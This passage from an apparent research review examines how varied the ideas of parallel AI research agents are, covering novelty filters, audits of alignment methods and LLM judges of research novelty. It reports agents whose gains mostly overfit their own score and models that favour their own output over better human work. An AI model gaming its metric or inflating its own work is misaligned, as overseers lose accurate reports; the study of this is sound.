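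Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tested variety directly, on jailbreaks. Seven teams started without a human idea, seven started all five copies from the same researcher's idea, and seven gave each copy a different researcher's idea. The different ideas raised the starting entropy to 1.9 bits (about 3.7 effective families), compared with 1.5 bits (about 2.8 families) for a shared idea. That advantage disappeared within about 20 methods per team, or four per copy. By the second half of the runs, all three groups were near 0.4 bits, or about 1.3 families. Their scores overlapped throughout, and the teams without human ideas finished highest.

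#### The novelty filter

In further runs on sycophancy and power seeking, a copy could train a method only if a judge, Claude Sonnet 5 with web search, rated it above 60 out of 100 for surprise. A high rating means a researcher who knew the literature would be unlikely to think of the method. The novelty score of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. Human researchers' ideas scored 36 on sycophancy and 41 on power seeking.

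On the tests that guided the search, the filtered run beat the ordinary one on sycophancy and matched it on power seeking. The researchers then ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge grades the replies. In these audits, the novel method was much safer than the ordinary one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, where it was barely better than no training.

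Two failures are too few to show whether novelty helps on average. The filter also measures how much an idea differs from published work, not from the other copies' ideas, so five copies could all pass it with the same unusual method.

#### Removing the forum

Without the forum and leaderboard, copies can't follow each other to the same method, but they also can't build on each other's results. On sycophancy, the best score after 150 methods fell from 23.3% to 17.1% when the researchers removed both. Each condition had only one run, and repeated runs of the same condition differed by more than this gap. In the same set of runs, a team with a saved copy of the literature survey but no internet access scored 29.4%, six points above the team that had everything, which also suggests that the noise is large.

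### Gains that the agents' score misses

Variety could also improve results in ways that the agents' own score doesn't measure. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a single agent that repeatedly edited a training program and kept the edits that raised its score. Over 300 rounds on four tasks, the agent kept changing different lines of code, but its changes became less varied in kind. Only 44% of the improvement in the score carried over to separate tests that the agent never saw.

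He and colleagues then rejected proposals that resembled recent edits and gave more weight to neglected kinds of change. The score improved 98.6% as much as before, but the share of the improvement that carried over rose to 71%. On a final set of tests that no part of the system used, the share rose from 41% to 67%. Multiplying the score improvement by this share gives a real improvement about 60% larger than the ordinary agent's. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 changed little.

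They also tested a random search, which drew edits at random from a list the model had proposed at the start. Its score rose only about half as much as the ordinary agent's, but 74% to 81% of the rise carried over, so its real improvement was 81% to 98% as large as the ordinary agent's. Much of the ordinary agent's gain from concentrating on a few kinds of edit was therefore overfitting to its own score.

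This is the best evidence that adding variety helps, although it comes from one agent at a time and three to five runs per task. It also limits what the August study can show, because that study compared different human ideas using only the score that guided the search. Audits in the study suggest that the final gains in that score can add little safety. On prompt injection (hidden instructions in the data a model reads), a method near the bottom of the leaderboard scored 7.8 on Petri's ten-point scale, where lower is safer. A method from the middle scored 2.5, and the winner scored 2.1. On deception, the middle method did as well as the winner.

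### Separate runs and combined runs

Copies can also follow different paths without being prompted for variety. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on a programming problem. The runs' best scores ranged from 68 to 100, and the gaps persisted after much more computing. In each run, the agent mostly refined the approach it had settled on early.

A laboratory could use these differences by running several copies and keeping the best, but with a fixed budget each copy gets less time. Across 13 tasks, one long run averaged 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. Splitting the same amount of computing equally among four runs and keeping the best averaged 0.54. The researchers' own method averaged 0.78. It starts with four short runs and continues from the best one. Twice more during the run, it starts four new copies with the leading copy's files but not its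 conversation. Each new copy gets about 6% of the budget, and the best becomes the new leader.

On a shape-packing task, three of the four new copies stayed near the leader's approach. The fourth switched to a different one and scored 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single runs. One copy with a different idea was enough here because the system could recognise it and the copy could build on the leader's work. Across 11 tasks, clearing the conversation without adding copies raised the average score from 0.45 to 0.55, adding copies without clearing the conversation raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71.

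The number of distinct solutions a system produces can be a poor guide to its results. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six agent systems on 18 research tasks. The two best performers moved far from the starting program but explored few directions. OpenEvolve produced the most distinct solutions, but it stayed closest to the starting program and ranked in the middle.

### Why Anthropic's two studies disagree

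In April, Anthropic's nine copies did much better with vague directions than without them. The table compares that result with the other direct tests of variety.

| Study | Change in variety | Effect on results | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audran-Reiss and colleagues | Prompts for similar ideas | Medal rate 6.9 and 8.4 points lower | 10 runs on each of 22 tasks |
| He and colleagues | Rejecting repeated kinds of edit | Same score, but more of the gain carried over | 3 to 5 runs on each of 4 tasks |
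| Wen and colleagues | Vague directions | 0.97 of the performance gap recovered, instead of less than 0.69 | 1 team of each kind |
| Chen, Wen and Kirchner | Five different human ideas | No gain | 7 teams of each kind on one failure |
| Chen, Wen and Kirchner | Novelty filter | Equal or better score, mixed audits | 2 failures |

#### The favoured method was already good

On sycophancy, the August researchers reran the search with rules that banned parts of the favoured method. Teams limited to supervised fine-tuning closed at most 4.5% of the gap with any data and 6.0% with public data, against 26.4% for the unrestricted team. Allowing self-distillation, which trains a model to match its own answers from a better setting, raised the result to 18.7%. The team that closed 4.5% had tried more methods than any other. Assigning branches to supervised fine-tuning just for variety would have wasted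 them.

On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both centered on training the model to answer under pressure as it does without it. The obvious idea seems to have been a good one there too.

In April, high-scoring methods came from well outside the few families that copies favoured when given no directions. One used signals from inside the strong model, one estimated how often the weak teacher was wrong, and one trained first on the examples the teacher was surest of. Because good methods were spread across so many families, a team that stayed in a few was likely to miss the best.

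#### The shared survey and leaderboard

Every August copy, including those that started from human ideas, reread the same survey and leaderboard before choosing its next method, so each starting idea soon had to compete with whichever method was leading. Li saw the same tendency to follow the leader in the search for a collision detector. The entropy of the designs fell from about 2.8 to 0.8 as the agents followed their leaderboard, then rose to 3.8 after the system reserved part of its budget for exploration.

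Sharing results can't be the whole explanation, because the April copies also read each other's findings and kept pursuing different ideas when they had directions. The kind of direction may matter more. The August copies received complete proposals and instructions to implement them first, switching only if something else clearly worked better. The April copies received only vague starting points, which Wen and colleagues had found to work better than ready-made ideas. Nobody has tried vague directions on the August problems.

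#### The size of the search

The August teams spent at most 240 agent-hours per failure, compared with 800 in April. But each August experiment trained for half an hour, while an April training run took up to two hours, so the two searches may have included similar numbers of experiments. If so, search size alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

A longer search would probably not have changed the August result. In two week-long runs with twelve copies each, the winning method came 15 hours before the end of one run and 80 hours before the end of the other. None of the later submissions, 41 in the one run and 112 in the other, did better.

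#### Chance

April's result comes from one team of each kind. The results of the five methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail have a standard deviation of 0.12. If each team's result were a single draw with that spread, two identical teams would differ by 0.28 or more about 9% of the time. The 9% figure is a guess, because the researchers picked those five methods as examples, but it makes luck a possible explanation, though not the most likely one.

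August's comparison of human ideas has seven teams of each kind, so luck affects it less, but it could easily miss a moderate benefit. The true difference must be about 1.5 times the standard deviation of identical teams' results to have an 80% chance of being detected.

### When variety pays

#### Several families contain a good solution

Suppose a laboratory has ten branches and ten idea families. In a good family, each branch has a 40% chance of working, and in the others no branch works. If the model's favourite family has a 50% chance of being good, putting all ten branches there succeeds about 50% of the time. Spreading them, with one branch in each family, succeeds 40% of the time if one family is good, 64% if two are, and 78% if three are. Spreading is better if at least two families are good. If the favourite has a 90% chance of being good, spreading is better only if at least five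 are.

#### Nobody knows which family is best

When results are a matter of degree, the best-of-n formula gives the condition. Let ρ be the share of the variance in results that comes from the choice of family, which is also the correlation between two branches in the same family. Let L be the favourite family's lead over the average family, in standard deviations. Ten branches in the favourite family gain L + sqrt(1 − ρ) × m_10 on average, and one branch in each of ten families gains m_10. Spreading is better when

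L < (1 − sqrt(1 − ρ)) × m_10

The lead depends on how well the model judges families. If its preferences have a correlation of r with the families' real quality, the favourite leads by r × sqrt(ρ) × m_10 on average. The m_10 cancels, and spreading is better when

r < (1 − sqrt(1 − ρ)) / sqrt(ρ)

The table uses the earlier example, in which branches have a standard deviation of 4 points.

| ρ | Spreading wins if the favourite leads by less than | Spreading wins if r is below |
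|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 points | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 points | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 4.2 points | 0.72 |

When families hardly differ, the choice matters little, so following the model's preference is fine. When the family determines almost all of the result, ten branches in the same family are close to ten repeats, and only a model with very good judgement should concentrate its branches in one family. A published literature that has already compared the methods raises r, which may be why the August copies lost nothing by following it. A laboratory has less reason to trust the model's first choice on a problem with little literature.

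#### Tests are cheap

A laboratory doesn't have to commit all its branches at the start. If a short test uses a tenth of the resources of a full branch, testing all ten families uses the equivalent of one branch. The other nine can go to the family that did best, and having nine branches instead of ten lowers the expected best result by only 0.05 standard deviations. If a test uses as much as a full branch, testing every family uses all ten branches. The August agents had a shared leaderboard and tests that used few resources, so they could converge and still switch when another method scored better.

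The test must also predict real quality. If it doesn't, a team will converge on whatever fits the test, as happened in He and colleagues' experiments. Varied proposals reduce that risk, and so does a second set of tests that the agents never see.

#### When variety wastes branches

Variety wastes branches when one family of ideas is clearly best, as on sycophancy, or when progress needs a long chain of steps. On a code-breaking task in Cai and colleagues' set, one long run averaged 155 points, compared with 145 for their branching method and 141 for the best of four short runs.

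The difficulty of the task matters too. Cai and colleagues had three Qwen models solve logic puzzles with 10 to 100,000 variables, with 8 to 32 runs for each model and size. When a puzzle was easy or far too hard for a model, all its runs ended with much the same result, so the best run was little better than the average. The runs differed most when the model achieved about half of what a strong conventional solver did.

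A laboratory can get a rough estimate of ρ from a pilot with two short branches in each of ten families. If the two results in a family are usually close while the families differ widely, the team should spread its branches across families until it knows which one is best. If two branches in the same family differ as much as branches in different families, the copies can follow their own preferences.

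## Blind spots that every copy shares

A pilot that compares ten idea families helps only if at least one of them is good. If no copy or planner proposes a good family, a team can divide its work well and still never try one.

Overlap statistics cannot reveal a shared blind spot, because they are calculated only from the ideas that the copies proposed. Suppose 96 copies spread evenly over eight families of ideas. The entropy is 3 bits, the highest possible for eight families, and no family appears only once, so the estimated chance that the next copy opens a new one is close to zero. These figures are the same whether the field has eight worthwhile families or thirty, but coverage is 100% in the first case and 27% in the second. If the copies have practically no chance of proposing a family, it stays missing however many of them run, so finding it takes information from outside the team.

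### Hypotheses that models leave out

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to look for such gaps. It uses 121,640 recent preprints, 68% of them in biology and the rest in medicine, chemistry and social science. OpenAI's o3-mini extracted each paper's hypotheses, the puzzle behind the study and the background facts. Twenty-six models then proposed their own hypotheses from the puzzle and the facts alone.

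In the paper's example, lenders make small loans to groups whose members are all liable if one defaults. These borrowers repay more often than similar people with individual loans. The human hypothesis is that they do so because members watch one another and pressure anyone who falls behind.

The puzzle must not reveal the answer. To set a threshold for detecting leaks, Bao and colleagues had a model reword 1,000 human hypotheses 20 times each, and found that an embedding similarity of 0.82 caught 95% of the rewordings. They discarded any puzzle or background with a sentence above that threshold. They also left out arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science and physics, because language models have trained on most of its papers.

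Researchers invited 112,101 authors to judge ideas derived from their own papers. Of these, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of them returned 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Each author received five model-written hypotheses, picked to differ from one another, and rated each one's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, as well as their own willingness to adopt it.

The 19 models that answered without extended reasoning produced the most similar hypotheses. The reasoning models produced a wider range, differing from people, from the other models and from one another. Reasoning may not be the cause, since the two groups also differed in other ways, and in Chen, Zhao and Cohan's tests, turning reasoning on made a model's ideas more uniform in kind. Bao and colleagues' other main finding matters more for a laboratory now, because most of the models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and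 today's strongest models all reason.

That finding concerns null hypotheses, which state that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. For the group loans, a null hypothesis would be that shared liability makes no difference and careful borrowers prefer group loans. People rarely proposed null hypotheses, and every model proposed them even less often. According to the paper's abstract, no model proposed them spontaneously, but the detailed results show lower rates rather than none. Part of the gap may exist because the human authors wrote down their hypotheses after finishing their studies, while the models had no results to go on.

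Two of the models were agents that could search the web, and they rarely proposed a null hypothesis either. Bao and colleagues suggest that scientists seldom publish null results, so there are few to find. A null hypothesis is also interesting only if people expected an effect, and papers often don't state that expectation. Bisht and colleagues add that laboratory researchers know things they never write down, such as which published recipes for a material reliably produce impurities.

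The same gap would matter for automated researchers. A team of copies could spend weeks refining a data filter without any copy proposing that the gain comes from longer training and the filter does nothing. Someone who notices this gap can easily close it by assigning one branch to try to show that the leading method has no effect, but gaps that nobody has noticed are harder to close.

Bao and colleagues also looked for effects on whole fields. In 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025, the share of abstracts without any null claim had been falling, then rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Other things changed in those years too, so the timing is only suggestive. They then simulated a field in which study i estimates effect j as

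estimate_ij = θ_j + B_j + ε_ij

Here θ_j is the true effect, B_j is a bias that AI-assisted studies share, and ε_ij is the study's own error. Averaging over more studies removes much of ε_ij but none of B_j. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the field's knowledge scored 0.76 when AI use did not suppress null results and 0.47 when it did. Both figures depend on the strengths the researchers assumed, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not measure it.

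### Copies as reviewers

A team can also lose an unusual idea after a copy has proposed it. Laboratories often have a model choose which proposals get computing time. If this reviewer keeps a proposal from family i with probability a_i, the chance that at least one of n copies has such a proposal accepted is 1 − (1 − p_i a_i)^n.

Suppose 2% of copies propose a good but unusual family of ideas. A fair reviewer that funds 10% of all proposals would fund 10% of these, but a reviewer with the same tastes as the proposers might fund only 2% of them.

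| Share of unusual proposals kept | Chance that one gets through, with 100 copies | Copies needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no review) | 87% | about 150 |
| 10% | 18% | about 1,500 |
| 2% | 4% | about 7,500 |

A reviewer that always rejects a family of ideas creates a blind spot, even though the copies propose those ideas. Adding critics doesn't remove blind spots. As Bisht and colleagues point out, critics and ranking steps only reorder ideas the model has already produced.

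#### Agreement with experts

Bao and colleagues gave three models the same rubric as the scientists. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality. Most of the models' ratings fell in the upper middle of the scale, and telling the models to use extreme scores barely widened the spread. The judge that could search the literature did best. Giving a judge a persona of the scientist, based on that scientist's own ideas, helped a little in most settings. For the judge with search, the gain was not significant, and its novelty ratings got worse when the persona conflicted with the papers the judge had found.

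Judges did better comparing two ideas directly than rating each one separately. The table shows how often they picked the idea that a scientist had rated as more novel.

| Judge | From separate ratings | From direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 53% |

The first column is below 50% probably because the judges often gave both ideas the same rating, which counted as a miss. The direct comparisons changed when the researchers reworded the question but kept its meaning. For comparison, two human reviewers of conference papers agree on which of two papers is better about 61% of the time.

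Training helped more than prompting. A small open model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings picked the more novel idea 69% of the time in biology and 64% in social science. A judge trained this way learns the experts' current taste, including any blind spots they have.

#### Judging novelty

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six LLM judges from OpenAI and Anthropic in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, a study led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). They took ideas from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. According to Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, 154 came from top-rated papers that reviewers had praised as original, and 145 from low-rated papers whose originality reviewers had disputed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote another 154 ideas, given only the name of a research area.

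One prompt told the judge that conference reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was which. A second prompt asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. On pairs of one human idea and one generated idea, dropping the reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points, to below 50%, and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. At least one of the two verdicts must be wrong on each of those pairs.

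Claude Opus 4.6 did well in some set-ups, scoring up to 92.5 out of 100 when it judged one idea at a time and the weaker ideas came from a basic generator. But telling those ideas from top conference papers is much easier than telling apart ten proposals from copies of one model.

Like the proposers, the judges also seem to favor ideas that combine existing work. When Sternlicht and colleagues removed a warning against crediting trivial or incremental ideas, every judge got worse at comparing human ideas with generated ones. The change made little difference when the judges compared two human ideas.

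Reading related papers helped only some judges, and sometimes hurt. One judge correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, but after reading papers that presented each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with unlimited literature search, scored 11 points below Opus 4.6 at ten times the cost.

*Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) also describes models' verdicts on novelty as disconnected from the reasoning they give for them. Its method reads a model's belief about novelty from its internal activations and feeds that belief back before the model answers, which improved results by an average of 22% over strong baselines. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), no model correctly placed any idea in the lowest of five novelty categories.

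#### Choosing between one model's proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the closest test to a laboratory choosing between its own branches. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research. Four researchers from a group of ten safety researchers scored each proposal separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the researcher's preference 77% of the time.

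The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels. This may be partly luck. With 92 pairs, a guessing model's score has a standard deviation of about 5 points, so by the best-of-n formula the best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence of real skill. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

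Baig and colleagues traced part of the failure to two biases. Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions in the rubric not to. When the researchers removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. A laboratory can therefore improve a model reviewer by hiding the question and averaging the model's probabilities over both orders.

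Before they discussed the proposals, the researchers themselves agreed with one another on only 53% of comparisons, little better than chance. The 77% applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected for having a clear winner.

#### Preferring its own work

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work. If a reviewing copy prefers other copies' work for the same reasons it prefers its own, it will rank a human colleague's better idea below the copies' ideas.

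Human reviewers have a similar bias. In Bao and colleagues' study, scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, even when they rated the quality as equal. A 0.2 rise in embedding similarity to a scientist's own hypothesis increased willingness to adopt as much as two extra points for novelty did on the nine-point scale. Replacing a model reviewer with one expert may therefore only exchange one set of blind spots for another. A better rule is to fund some proposals by lottery from those that meet a basic standard of soundness, so that no single reviewer's taste decides everything.

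### Evidence that models see what people miss

Models judge better when they can correct themselves using experimental results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems and had a fixed coding agent run them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used its experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each of its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

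Models have also found methods that experienced people missed. In Anthropic's August study of alignment failures, 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. A list of the experts' ideas would therefore have been incomplete. But the agents had far more time, so the result doesn't show that an agent has better ideas than a person given the same number of hours. In the April experiment, too, some of the best methods came from outside the families that copies favour when left alone.

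People chose the problem in all of these studies, and choosing problems may be what models do worst. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. A team of copies is probably more likely to share a blind spot about which question to ask than about how to test an answer.

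### Looking for missing ideas

#### Withheld human ideas

A laboratory can collect human proposals that the copies have never seen, such as unpublished internal projects or papers from after the models' training data ends. It then gives a hundred copies the puzzle and background, as Bao and colleagues did, and has someone sort the copies' ideas and the human ones into families without knowing their source. If no copy proposes a given human idea, the chance that any one copy would propose it is below about 3%.

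Published work can serve the same purpose on a larger scale. Zhong and colleagues gave six models literature only up to 2025, then compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the human work well in broad direction but much less well in concrete approach. A laboratory should therefore count matches by specific method as well as by family of ideas, since a team can cover a family and still miss the method that works.

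Withheld ideas can also test the reviewer. The laboratory takes human ideas that later succeeded, rewrites them in the copies' template, mixes them with the copies' proposals and counts how many of the human ideas the reviewer keeps. This gives a direct estimate of a_i. If the reviewer keeps 10% of all proposals but only 2% of the successful human ones, it is filtering out the ideas the team most needs.

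#### Past discoveries

Another test is to give copies only the literature from before a discovery and check whether any of them propose it. Most famous discoveries won't work, because the models' training data includes them. Bisht and colleagues describe the case of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a crystal pattern that accepted theory had ruled out and faced years of hostility before other scientists accepted it. A copy that proposes this discovery now may just be recalling it. The test needs discoveries made after the training data ends, or an invented world with a hidden rule known only to the laboratory.

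The test should include evidence that contradicts the accepted view. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ding and Li, which found that models in simulated discovery tasks could extend known results but consistently failed to notice anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. A laboratory can give each copy one anomalous measurement and count how many copies question the theory and how many blame the instrument.

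If no copy makes the discovery, the laboratory can investigate why by giving the copies hints, first the broad direction and then the mechanism. If the copies propose the idea as soon as they know the direction, better planning can lead them to it. If they propose it only after a nearly complete description, the laboratory needs a different source of ideas.

#### A second source

Ecologists estimate how many animals live in an area by catching and marking some, then seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The same calculation works for idea families. If the copies find n_1 families, a second source finds n_2, and m families appear in both, the estimated total is

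N = n_1 × n_2 / m

Suppose the copies find eight families and a group of outside researchers finds ten, five of which the copies also found. Together the two lists contain 13 families, and the formula gives an estimated total of 16, so about three are missing from both.

The estimate assumes that the two sources search independently. If they have read the same papers, they will share more families and the estimate will be too low, so it is best treated as a minimum. With seven shared families instead of five, the lists together contain 11 families and the estimate is 11.4, which suggests that almost nothing is missing. A second AI model is a weak second source because different models tend to make the same mistakes. People from another discipline, or a systematic list of every combination of data, objective and training method, would be more independent.

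The families that only the second source found are more useful than the estimate. The example has five, and the laboratory can assign each one to a branch as its direction.
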